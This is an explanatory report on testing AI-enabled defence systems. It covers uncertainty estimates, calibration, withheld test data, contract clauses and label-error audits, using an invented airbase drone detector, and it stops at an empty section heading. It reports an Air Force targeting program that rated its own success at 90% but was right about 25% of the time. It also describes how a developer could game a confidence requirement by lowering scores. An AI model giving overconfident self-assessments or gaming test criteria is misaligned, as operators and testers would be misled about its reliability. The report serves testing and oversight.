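# Uncertainty Estimates and Training-Data Quality in the Testing of AI-Enabled Defence Systems

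## What testers need to know about a learned model

Armed forces are buying more systems that use learned models, which are programs whose behaviour developers fit to example data instead of writing by hand. Typical military uses include finding vehicles in aerial video and sorting sensor tracks. Before a defence ministry fields such a system, its testers have to judge how well it performs and where it fails, but they can try only a small part of the conditions it will meet. To assess how it will perform in the rest, they need measured uncertainty, meaning how far a single model output or test score can be relied on, and an assessment of the model's training data.

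A US Air Force trial shows how uncertainty estimates and training-data quality are connected. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described it in 2021, and the original press account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental target-recognition program had performed well on data from one sensor, which looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. By Simpson's account, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data. He was more worried that the program's own estimate of its success rate was 90%. He attributed the problem to the training data rather than the algorithm.

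Simpson gave round figures, and Defense One did not report the program's name, the number of images or the definition of a correct answer. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so an outsider cannot tell which change lowered the success rate. Military Times later described the 25% as the success rate "in real conditions", but the original report describes only a test of an experimental program. One anecdote also cannot give a general failure rate for target recognition. Still, if Simpson's figures are even roughly right, a program's stated confidence and its observed success rate can differ by about 65 percentage points.

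An invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates the testers' problem. A camera at an airbase feeds a learned model that must tell small drones from birds and warn the guards of the drones. The developer has 50,000 labelled images. The model must detect at least 90% of drone approaches, and five factors describe the conditions: light, background, range, drone type and weather. One approach may yield hundreds of nearly identical images, so a high score on images is not yet evidence of how many approaches the model will detect.

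### How developers train a model, and who holds which data

The drone detector is trained by supervised learning, in which people give every training image the right answer, called a label. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, called parameters; computer vision models can have hundreds of millions. The training program runs images through the function, scores how well the outputs match the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. It repeats this until the score stops improving. Nobody writes a rule for telling drones from birds, and the model can use any pattern that separates the labels. If most of the drone images show open sky and most of the bird images show trees, the model may rely partly on the background.

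A function this flexible can also fit chance features of its training images. This is called overfitting, and it makes the score on those images a poor predictor of performance on others. Developers and testers therefore keep separate datasets. The table follows the scheme in *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out the Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems. The manual concentrates on supervised learning as the most mature area.

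| Dataset | Who has it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Setting the model's parameters |
| Validation | Developer | Checking progress and choosing settings of the training process, such as the number of layers in the model |
| Test | Developer and testers | Measuring what the trained model can and cannot do |
| Independent test | Testers only | Measuring performance on inputs the developer has never had |

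Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30% of their data for testing, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). For the drone detector, that would be 5,000 to 15,000 images. But a random share of one collection comes from the same cameras and the same weeks as the rest. If the Air Force had held back a random tenth of its oblique images, the score on them would have given little indication of how the model performed on images taken from above. The independent test dataset therefore has to meet stricter conditions. The Department of Defense's manual requires it to share no item with the other three datasets, represent operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and contain new examples from outside the range of the training data. It loses its value once it leaks, because any images the developer uses to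 improve the model become, in effect, training data.

Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same images can produce different models. A test result therefore applies only to the trained version that was tested, and a retrained detector needs new evidence even if its designers changed nothing else.

Testers carry out developmental testing while the design can still change, to find faults and inform the engineers. For the drone detector, a team might run stored images through the model, darkening them step by step, and record which drone types it stops detecting. In operational testing, real users operate the complete system in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. Guards would work a night shift with the alarms switched on while a test team flew drones at the fence without notice. A system that does well in developmental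 testing may still do poorly in operational testing, because the computer at the airfield may run a compressed version of the model that behaves differently, or the alarms may come so often that the guards start to ignore them. The manual's procedures therefore cover the effects of compression and the user's ability to notice and react to unexpected behaviour, as well as the model's accuracy.

### Why testers cannot fill the gaps by interpolation

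If testers divide each of the five factors into four levels, they have 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations, and ten flights in each would come to 10,240 flights. Even then, a level such as "dusk" would cover a wide range of light, and no two images from the same combination would match pixel for pixel. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, came to the same view of training data in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). It said that the world is too varied and changes too fast for one dataset to hold every scenario, that rare events are hard to collect, and that only simulation can supply events that have not yet happened. The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Besides the number of possible inputs, it cites the models'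 sensitivity to small changes, their complex dependence on training data, and the pace at which developers alter the systems under test.

Testers of aircraft and artillery cannot try every condition either, so they use design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for choosing a limited set of test points and estimating performance between them. This works because physical systems mostly change smoothly from one condition to the next, and because engineers know in advance where they do not, as with aircraft near the speed of sound. The guidebook warns that learned models do not always respond smoothly. The usual methods assume that the response is continuous and that the scatter at the tested points bounds the error between them. Where those assumptions fail, testers will overestimate how predictable the model is and overlook its worst cases. In most applications, there is no theory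 for predicting where the sudden changes lie.

Suppose the drone detector catches 96% of approaches at 500 metres and 88% at 1,500 metres. Its rate at 1,000 metres might be only 60% if a drone at that distance fills about as many pixels as the gulls that dominate the bird images. Testers who measured only the first two rates and drew a straight line between them would estimate 92% at 1,000 metres, comfortably above the requirement, and could not detect the error from those measurements.

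The Department of Defense still considers design of experiments useful for measuring average performance. For the worst case, it recommends using each result to choose the next test, so that the team can find failures between the planned points. It also expects that test points may have to be closer together and cover a wider range than in the usual plans. Average and worst-case performance need separate evidence because a good average is weak evidence about the worst case.

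### Two quantities that share the word "confidence"

Output uncertainty is how likely a single output of the model is to be wrong, or how wrong it may be. If the detector marks a dark shape as a drone, the output uncertainty is the chance that the shape is something else, such as a gull. Test-result uncertainty is how far a measured score may be from the true performance because the test was finite. If the test team flies 200 approaches and the detector catches 184, the score is 92%, but another 200 flights would probably give a somewhat different score.

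A confidence score is the probability a model attaches to its own output, say 0.9 for "drone", whether or not that probability is accurate. A common design converts raw scores for the permitted answers into numbers that add up to one. If "drone" and "bird" are the only permitted answers, the model has to label a child's kite as one or the other, and the calculation does not check whether the image resembles anything in the training data. This is one way scores can stay at 0.9 while the model's answers become less accurate.

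A confidence interval is a range computed from test results by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, commonly 95%. For 184 detections in 200 approaches, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 95%. The requirement of 90% falls inside it, so the flights have not settled whether the detector meets the requirement. With 1,840 detections in 2,000 approaches, the score would be the same but the interval would narrow to about 91% to 93%. The extra flights would not make the dark shape over the fence any less ambiguous to the guard. The interval is valid only if the flights were independent of one another and typical of the conditions of interest, so 2,000 flights on sunny mornings would give a narrow interval only for the detection rate on sunny mornings.

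In the Air Force case, the 90% was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, and the 25% was a test score. The test score has no confidence interval because nobody published the number of images. If there had been only 20 images and 5 right answers, a 95% interval would run from around 10% to nearly 50%, which is very wide but still far below 90%.

Output uncertainty has two origins, and testers separate them because the remedies differ. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. At long range a drone and a crow may each be a smudge of six pixels, and another 50,000 training images of smudges would not make them distinguishable. A better lens might help, as might a rule that the detector gives no alarm beyond a certain distance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training images show only four-rotor drones, the output may be unreliable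 for a small fixed-wing drone even when the picture is sharp, and adding relevant training images would help. In practice the two mix, and a single confidence score does not show how much of each is present.

Distribution shift, a difference between a model's training or calibration data and the data it processes in use, is a common source of epistemic uncertainty. For example, a detector trained on summer images may be used in January, when snow covers the airfield. Shift can also develop slowly after fielding as opponents change their drones or tactics, so a result that was sound on the day of the test may no longer hold.

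### Why an uncertainty figure is only as good as the data behind it

Suppose the developer of the drone detector collects 1,000 outputs with a confidence score of 0.9 and finds that 900 of them are correct. The score matches the observed share exactly. Specialists call such agreement calibration, and on this evidence the detector has it. Now the testers sort the same outputs by light:

| Light | Outputs scored 0.9 | Correct | Share correct |
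|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 950 | 870 | 92% |
| Dusk | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The 90% figure holds for this collection of images and any other with the same mixture. At dusk, four in ten of these outputs would be wrong, although the score had led the guards to expect one in ten. If half of the base's alarms came at dusk, the share correct would fall to about 76%, even though the model and its scores had not changed. According to the National Academies committee, measurements made during training are valid for operations only if the training data represent the conditions of deployment. Simpson's program is an extreme case, because the original data may not have included the new conditions at all.

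Inspecting the data would have revealed the shortage of dusk images before anyone computed a score. It could not have shown how much the shortage affects performance, because some gaps do little harm. A model may, for example, perform well against a background that was rare in its training data. To judge the effect, testers need the measured 60%, which rests on only 50 outputs and has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 73%. The shortage of dusk images both worsens performance at dusk and makes that performance harder to measure precisely. More dusk images would help with both problems, provided that the developer has no access to the ones used for testing. Testers can sort results by light only if someone recorded the light with every image and the contract lets them see the record.

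## What the rules ask for, and what to write into the contract

In the United States, testers who need such records can cite DOD Manual 5000.101, the source of the four-dataset scheme. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to AI-enabled systems that any part of the Department of Defense acquires. CSIAC (2025), a department-sponsored information centre, says that manuals set out what test teams must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. A contract writer can therefore treat the manual as an obligation and the guidebook on developmental testing as advice.

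The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of actions by trial and error, and generative AI, which produces text or images. The department intends to add them once it has mature test procedures. The manual covers the drone detector but would not cover a language model that summarised each night's alarms for the base commander, even if the guards used both on the same screen.

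The text appears to be unchanged. In July 2026 the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official index of directives and manuals, still listed the December 2024 version with no amendment. (The Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

### What a programme must document and hand over

Each programme needs a data management and validation plan. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the plan has to identify the training, validation and test datasets and record their quality, their limits and how the developer prepared them. It must also describe the data's history, provide for updates, and keep metadata (data about the data, such as the hour and place of each image) that reflect the expected operating environment. For the drone detector, the plan would name the airfields and months the images came from, state who labelled them, and explain how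 the base would add images when a new type of drone appeared.

The testers must withhold the independent test dataset from the developer. The programme manager and the testers together appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain it. The manual does not define how independent this agent must be, so the contract should rule out anyone who works for the developer. The manual also gives the option of expanding the dataset over time to cover more of the operating conditions. This makes it harder to compare versions of the model. If the detector scores 92% on this year's images and 90% on next year's, the model may have become worse or the images may have become harder. Testers can tell which only if they keep part of the dataset fixed.

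The manual also calls for a short data card, which describes a dataset's sources, labelling methods and intended use, and a short model card, which reports a model's measured performance and its limits. The programme's test strategy must include both, yet the manual's passage on data management requires them only "as necessary". The contract can remove the doubt by listing both as deliverables. It should also specify their contents, because the manual's definition of a data card does not include the number of images in each condition. A card could list every camera, date and labelling rule without revealing a shortage of dusk images. The testers have to address coverage in their own plans, which must relate the training data to the test data by origin and by expected operating conditions.

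The testers cannot do that without the training data, so the programme manager must give them access to it, along with its metadata and the model's technical specifications. The manager must also secure the data rights the testers need to evaluate the model. The testers advise on the contract. According to the manual, they should seek the developer's computing environment, the training and validation datasets, the trained parameters and the settings of the training process, all in enough detail to check the developer's results.

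Operational testers must also define when a test is adequate, and the manual gives two example criteria. Diversity is how much the test dataset differs from the training dataset. Sufficiency is whether the data include the combinations of features that occur in operations. A programme needs something like both, because test images from the same cameras and weeks as the training images would add little diversity, while pictures of drones over Arctic sea ice would be very diverse but useless to an inland airbase. The manual gives no formula or minimum value for either criterion, but a later section of this report shows how testers can compute them.

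### No measure of uncertainty and no pass mark

The Department of Defense names three performance measures in the manual. For the drone detector, accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, precision is the share of alarms that are real drones, and recall is the share of real drones that set off an alarm. None of them uses the confidence score. Suppose two detectors raise the same 1,000 alarms, of which 900 are real drones. The first gives every alarm a score of 0.9 and the second gives every alarm 0.99. Their accuracy, precision and recall are identical, but guards who trusted the second detector's scores would expect 10 false alarms and get 100.

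The manual does not cover calibration or any other measure of output uncertainty. Where it uses the word "confidence", it means trust between the user and the system. It addresses uncertainty in test results only indirectly, in the optional item on growing the independent test dataset. That item mentions covering the operating conditions "with statistical significance" but gives no level or interval width. The manual also sets no pass mark for any measure, and leaves each programme to set the performance it needs in its own requirements.

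This is reasonable, because no single threshold could suit both a missile warning system and software that sorts spare parts. But it leaves the matter entirely to whoever writes the requirements. If the requirements do not mention the confidence score, a programme can follow the manual and never find out whether predictions scored at 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

Other official guidance does not fill the gap. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for issuing methods and best practices for testing AI, and the Department of Defense's guidebook has a section on that office's test frameworks. But a contractor does not have to meet a measure that a framework recommends unless the contract requires it. The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU states, lists uncertainty calibration, which the American manual omits, as a metric in its paper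 on trustworthy AI. A metric still needs a threshold and a test dataset before a supplier can fail it. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936 (2024) covers the governance, development and assurance of AI over a system's whole life. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), by the ministry's Responsible AI Senior Officers, describes the ministry's move from policy to practice.

The Pentagon has set contract terms on uncertainty for one class of system, large language models, which the test manual excludes. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that guidance of October 2026 calls for these models to prioritise factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A model that added "this may be wrong" to every answer would acknowledge uncertainty, but it wouldn't help users decide which answers to doubt. Suppliers have 15 business days to respond to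 a notice that an output may break the terms.

### Whether training data need accreditation

Accreditation is the official acceptance of data or a model for one stated use. It follows verification, which checks that the data or model matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it represents the real world well enough for that use. The Department of Defense (2024) set its policy on all three in Instruction 5000.61, which covers models, simulations "and associated data".

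The instruction's stated aim is credible modelling and simulation, so it is debatable whether it also covers the data used to train a model. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense takes the view that training data do need verification, validation and accreditation, but warns that a learned model is not a "model" in the modelling and simulation sense. The developer's 50,000 photographs of drones and birds would therefore need accreditation, meaning an official's acceptance for a stated use, on the guidebook's reading but not on a narrow reading of the instruction. Simulated test data are a clearer case, because Manual 5000.101 applies the instruction to any simulation that supplements live data in judging effectiveness. Testers who generated pictures of drones over snow would need accreditation for the simulator.

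When the guidebook appeared, there was no official guidance on how to comply, and it left the subject for a future edition. None seems to have followed. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no such document between February 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence, because the log for that period also omits a guidebook on autonomous systems that the Department of Defense (2025) completed in September 2025. The autonomy guidebook lists Instruction 5000.61 among the relevant policies.

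Meanwhile, a programme can write its own acceptance of the training data, stating the use it covers. For the drone detector, a named official might accept the images "for training a detector of four-rotor drones, by day, at up to 1,500 metres, without snow". Anyone who later proposed to use the detector in snow would have to go back to that official.

### A requirement that a detector can fail

A weak requirement for the drone detector would read: "The system shall give an accurate confidence score with every alarm." It does not define accuracy, name the test data or state the conditions. The developer could claim that the 1,000 outputs in the earlier example met this requirement, despite the errors at dusk.

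A testable version, again with invented numbers, might read:

> At least 85% of drone alarms with a confidence score of 0.9 or higher shall be correct at each light level (day, dusk and night). The government will test the final version of the detector on the airfield computer, using data withheld from the developer. At each light level, the test will include at least 300 such alarms, each from a separate drone approach or bird sighting, and ten bird sightings for every drone approach. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct alarms shall be 85% or higher at each light level. Only alarms with a score of 0.9 or higher count towards the requirement to detect 90% of drone approaches.

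In the earlier example, applying the 85% limit to each light level separately changes the verdict. Together, the 1,000 outputs would pass, because the interval for 900 correct starts at 88%. The day outputs would also pass, because their interval starts at about 90%. The dusk outputs, with 30 correct out of 50, would fail, because their interval starts at about 45%.

The minimum number of alarms matters just as much. If 45 of the 50 dusk outputs (90%) had been correct, the interval would still have started at 79%, and the detector would have failed for lack of evidence. With 270 correct out of 300, the same 90%, the interval would have started at 86%. Counting each approach or sighting once prevents a single flight from supplying 300 nearly identical alarms.

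The contract should state the ratio of birds to drones in the test, because the share of high-scoring alarms that are correct depends heavily on it. Suppose the detector gives a high-scoring alarm for 90% of drone approaches and 1% of bird sightings. In a test with 100 drones and 1,000 birds, it raises 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 90% are correct. With 100 drones and 10,000 birds, the same detector raises 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only 47% are correct. The ratio in the contract should therefore come from counts at the base. If the testers cannot film that many birds, they can measure the alarm rates for drones and birds separately and calculate the share for the ratio at the base.

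Without the last sentence of the requirement, a developer could meet it by lowering all the scores so that only the most obvious drones reached 0.9. Nearly all the high-scoring alarms would be correct, but the guards would get a high score for very few of the drones they needed to know about.

This wording requires roughly 300 drone approaches at each of three light levels, though recordings could supply some of them. At least 268 of 300 alarms would have to be correct. A detector whose true share of correct alarms was 90% would fall short about three times in ten at each light level, while one with a true share of 93% would almost always pass. Developers will respond by raising their price or asking for a lower limit. It is better to negotiate this before signing, when the parties can still weigh the cost of extra flights against the harm from false alarms.

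### Clauses on data and model access

The requirement is of little use if testers lack the records to check it. The clauses below would give them those records for the drone detector. The manual supports access to the datasets, metadata, parameters and training settings. The clauses also require the labellers' individual answers, the flight numbers and the unconverted scores, which the manual does not list.

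| Subject | What the contract provides | What testers can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | The government may keep and copy the training and validation images, and share them with its test contractors, after the contract ends | Test again when the developer updates the detector or has left the programme |
| Labels | The developer delivers the labelling instructions and each labeller's original answers | Look for wrong or disputed labels |
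| Metadata | Every image carries its time, camera, light, background, range, drone type, weather and flight number | Sort results by condition and keep images of one flight out of both training and test data |
| Model access | The developer delivers the trained parameters, the training settings and the raw scores before conversion | Repeat the developer's results and find out whether poor scores are correctable |
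| Versions | The developer numbers each trained version and reports the data behind it | Match each test result to the version on the airfield computer |
| Withheld data | The developer receives summary results but no independent test images | Use the dataset again for the next version |

The row on withheld data will cause friction, because engineers who are told that the detector fails at dusk can do little about it without seeing the failures. Testers can release some of the failed images and replace them in the test set with new ones. The released images then count as development data.

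Developers also have reasons to resist the items in the first and fourth rows. Their images and parameters may be trade secrets or belong to someone else. The Department of Defense's list for contracts includes access to the developer's computing environment, which suggests a partial answer. Government testers could then examine the images on the developer's premises without taking copies, although they would need continued access to repeat the work after the system is fielded.

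These clauses are still needed under the Pentagon's newer software policy. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes an instruction of September 2026 under which contracts must secure enough intellectual property and data rights for long-term operation, maintenance, modification and cybersecurity, but testing is not on the list. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the same instruction requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software". That rule concerns AI tools that help programmers write code, and a programme office should not assume that it covers 50,000 drone and bird images.

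Contract writers also cannot count on learning from earlier purchases. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including the Department of Defense. It recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically, and the agencies agreed.

### The dispute over speed

Since January 2026, the Pentagon's leaders have treated testing as a possible obstacle to fielding AI. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. In a speech that January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now regards such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team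 Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

US law requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full-rate production, and the board cannot waive that. A camera system for one airbase would probably not count as a major programme, so this requirement would not apply to it. Manual 5000.101 is a departmental rule, so its data cards, adequacy criteria and terms on access to training data seem open to waiver. Contract clauses offer some protection, because a waiver of the manual would not release the developer from a signed promise to deliver metadata. Officials could still decide not to enforce that promise.

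Parts of the strategy could help testers. Officials who refuse a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days, and programmes must document their interfaces well enough for outsiders to connect to a system without the main contractor. But the data orders cover only the department's own data, so access to images that a developer owns still depends on the contract.

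Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants units to try systems in the field, report back within days and receive frequent updates. His argument has merit for the airbase. If guards without a detector notice half of all drone approaches, and 20 approaches occur during an extra year of testing, the guards would miss 10. A detector that caught 80% would miss four, so the delay would result in six more missed drones.

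That calculation assumes the 80% detection rate is known. If the detector caught only 25%, as the Air Force's program did with its new sensor, and the guards watched the sky less because they had it, fielding it early could leave the base worse off. Telling the two cases apart does not take a year. The 95% interval is about 58% to 92% for 16 detections in 20 test flights, and about 11% to 47% for 5 in 20. A small independent trial in the right conditions can justify limited early use, but relying on the detector at night or in snow requires more evidence. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger argument for shortening test schedules than for giving up independent tests or access to data.

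*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an article in War on the Rocks, criticises the strategy without defending the old process. It argues that the removal of barriers was long overdue, but that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. The article is mainly about generative models, which the strategy wants the department to adopt soon after release. It argues that compressed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has mapped its failures, and then they bypass it. It also reports that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects. The missed deadline shows that removing rules was not enough to produce results on time, but it does not show that more testing would have helped.

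Better-organised testing could save time as well. The GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practice of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the auditors recommended involving testers earlier, testing in repeated rounds with digital tools, and gathering users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed adapting test safety rules to systems with no crew aboard, where a failure poses a different risk to human life (CNAS, 2025). Neither change would require testers to accept weaker evidence about the model.

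All of this work requires staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive. That office issued Manual 5000.101 and must approve exceptions to it for the programmes it oversees. In contrast, the armed services committees of both houses of Congress sought more oversight by including cross-functional teams for managing and assessing AI models in their fiscal 2026 defence bills, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The four pillars of President Trump's June 2026 national security directive include both faster adoption and assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*.

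On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the department applies its guidelines for responsible AI, which include testing and monitoring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts in February, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan were incomplete in April. The working council that should share solutions across the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors about problems during that period that better collaboration could have eased. The department accepted the recommendations to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter.

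The auditors also surveyed officials on ten projects, including target recognition and surveillance tools. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The GAO chose these ten from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the answers do not give a rate for the whole department. They also describe procedures, not system performance. Requirements are relatively easy to correct while a project is at an early stage. Once the contract is signed, adding a limit on false alarms at dusk or a right to see the flight numbers means negotiating with a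 developer who has already won the work.

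## Checking the training data for errors

Under the contract clauses, the testers receive the drone detector's 50,000 images with their labels and metadata. They then trace where the images came from, read the data card, check the files, audit the labels, look for duplicates and overlap with the test data, and look for outliers and signs of tampering, recording the results as they go. They follow this order because later checks depend on earlier ones. For example, if the flight numbers are missing, nobody can tell whether two datasets contain frames from the same flight.

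### Origin, data card and files

Developers often build datasets out of older ones, so two collections with different names may share footage. *AVID* (2026) describes a dataset of birds and drones in visible and infrared light. According to its documentation, which works like a data card, all the footage came from an earlier dataset by Svanström and colleagues. Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti (2025), in *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation*, also trained a detector partly on videos from Svanström and colleagues. A developer who trained on one of these collections and tested on the other might unknowingly use the same footage for both.

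Next, the testers compare the card with the files. AVID's documentation lists 28,790 pairs of frames from 102 videos for training and 3,250 pairs from 13 videos for validation, matching its stated totals of 32,040 pairs and 115 videos. If the drone detector's figures did not add up, someone might have lost or added images since the developer wrote the card. The card should also explain how people made the labels. For *xView* (2018), a dataset of overhead images, trained annotators at a single facility followed detailed guidelines and received immediate feedback from reviewers. That process is sound, but the testers would still need a measured error rate.

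A program can do most of the file checks. *A2A-UAV* (2026), which presents a dataset of drones filmed from the air, checked for missing or unreadable images, duplicate records, labels outside its list of 15, and bounding boxes (the rectangles that mark objects) that ran off the image. It also excluded every sample with more than one box in an image. That suits a dataset of single drones, but the same rule at the airbase would remove every image of two drones arriving together. The testers should therefore ask the developer for a list of deleted images and the reasons for each deletion. They should also set aside any image without a flight number, since nobody knows which other images came from the same flight.

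### How many labels are wrong

The most direct way to estimate the error rate is to check a random sample. Suppose experts relabel 400 of the 50,000 images without seeing the original labels, and find 12 of the originals wrong. The estimated error rate is then 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. Across all 50,000 images, that is about 1,500 wrong labels, with an interval of about 850 to 2,600.

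This interval assumes that errors occur independently, but they often come in batches. Laroca and colleagues found badly inconsistent labels in two of the 77 videos supplied by the organisers of a drone-versus-bird competition. They suspected that deleted frames at the start of the videos had put the labels out of step with the pictures. If a few such flights contain most of the errors, the interval is too narrow, so the sample should cover many flights.

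As with the confidence scores, a good average can hide poor results at dusk. If 2,500 of the 50,000 images show dusk, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 20 of them, so the testers should draw a separate, larger sample of dusk images.

Experts don't always agree on the right label, and the usual measure of agreement between two of them is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

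κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of images on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose they agree on 360 of 400 images, or 90%. If each calls half the images drones, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Now suppose each calls only 30 images drones, and they agree on 10 of those. They still agree on 360 images, but 350 of these are images both call birds. Chance agreement is now about 86%, and kappa falls to 0.28.

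A low kappa suggests unclear instructions or ambiguous images. Both people may make the same mistake, especially if they see a suggested answer, so a high kappa does not prove the labels right. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared annotators' answers with and without a suggested class. Suggesting a class raised its share of the answers by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in one dataset, but had no such effect in a dataset of street scenes.

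An audit of 400 images leaves nearly all the wrong labels in place. Confident learning is a method for finding more of them. The team divides the images into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth. It repeats this until every image has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. For each class, the method then takes the images with that label and averages the probabilities the models gave to that class. If an image labelled "bird" has a drone probability above the drone average, the method counts it as a probable drone. From these counts it estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that many images, starting with those whose label has a much lower probability than the best alternative, such as 0.03 for "bird" and 0.97 for "drone".

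For video, all frames from a flight must go in the same one of the five parts. Otherwise, if all 250 frames of a flight have the wrong label, the model can learn the mistake from 200 of them, and its predictions will then match the wrong labels on the other 50. The method also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class and not on the particular image, which is doubtful if the drones that labellers mistake for birds are mostly distant ones.

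### What audits of well-known datasets have found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Five online workers then judged each flagged item, or each item in a random sample for the largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and on average 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for sketches and averaged at least 3.3%.

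For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the estimated error rate was 5.8%. Experts then re-examined nearly 2,000 of its images, including some that the method had not flagged, and judged 16% of the unflagged labels wrong. That put the total closer to 20%, although in more than half of the errors among unflagged images, two labels applied to the picture. A search for suspicious labels therefore can't give the error rate unless reviewers also sample the images it didn't flag. But the search does save time. The experts took an average of 67 seconds per image, so one person would need about 930 hours to check all 50,000 drone and bird images at that pace.

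In datasets for object detection, where each object needs its own box, the most common error is a missing label. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four such datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. Of the visible objects, 41.5% had no label in the original KITTI dataset and 11.1% had none in Cityscapes, both of which are sets of street scenes. The KITTI figure counts areas that the dataset's creators had deliberately left unlabelled. Most of the missing objects were small or ambiguous, as a drone at long range would be. One detector trained on the original KITTI labels scored 78.5 out of 100 against them but 27.3 against the new ones, partly because the definition of an object had changed.

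The same study compared three published methods for finding label errors with a much simpler one, which lists the detector's most confident detections that have no matching label. The simpler method did best on all four datasets, but at its best setting it found only 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best search methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

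The drone-versus-bird competition data also had gaps of this kind. Birds appeared often in the videos, but the organisers had labelled only the drones. One of the two badly labelled videos was among the seven that Laroca and colleagues used for validation. They discovered the errors while investigating poor scores that were not due to the detector.

Much less is public about error rates in military datasets. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) tests a method for training models when some labels are wrong, using radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The method does not measure how many labels are wrong in a working military dataset, so each programme has to measure its own error rate.

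### How wrong test labels distort the score

If 3% of the labels in a test set of drones and birds are wrong, a perfect detector scores 97%, because every mislabelled image counts against it. A detector that is right on 95% of the images would score about 92%. A detector that has learned the labellers' mistakes from the training data could score above 97% by repeating them.

Labelling errors can lower the recorded detection rate far more when birds outnumber drones. If a test has 100 drone approaches and 1,000 bird sightings, the ratio in the example contract, and 3% of each have the wrong label, the records will show 127 drones, of which 97 are real and 30 are birds. A perfect detector raises an alarm only for the 97 real drones, so its recorded detection rate is 76% and it fails a 90% requirement.

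For test flights, the testers can take the labels from flight logs, as *A2A-UAV* did to identify the drone in each recording. Bird sightings have no such logs, so two experts should check every one, including those where the detector and the label agree. Checking only the disagreements inflates the score, because it corrects the label errors that count against the detector but misses those where the detector makes the same error.

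### Whether large models need clean labels

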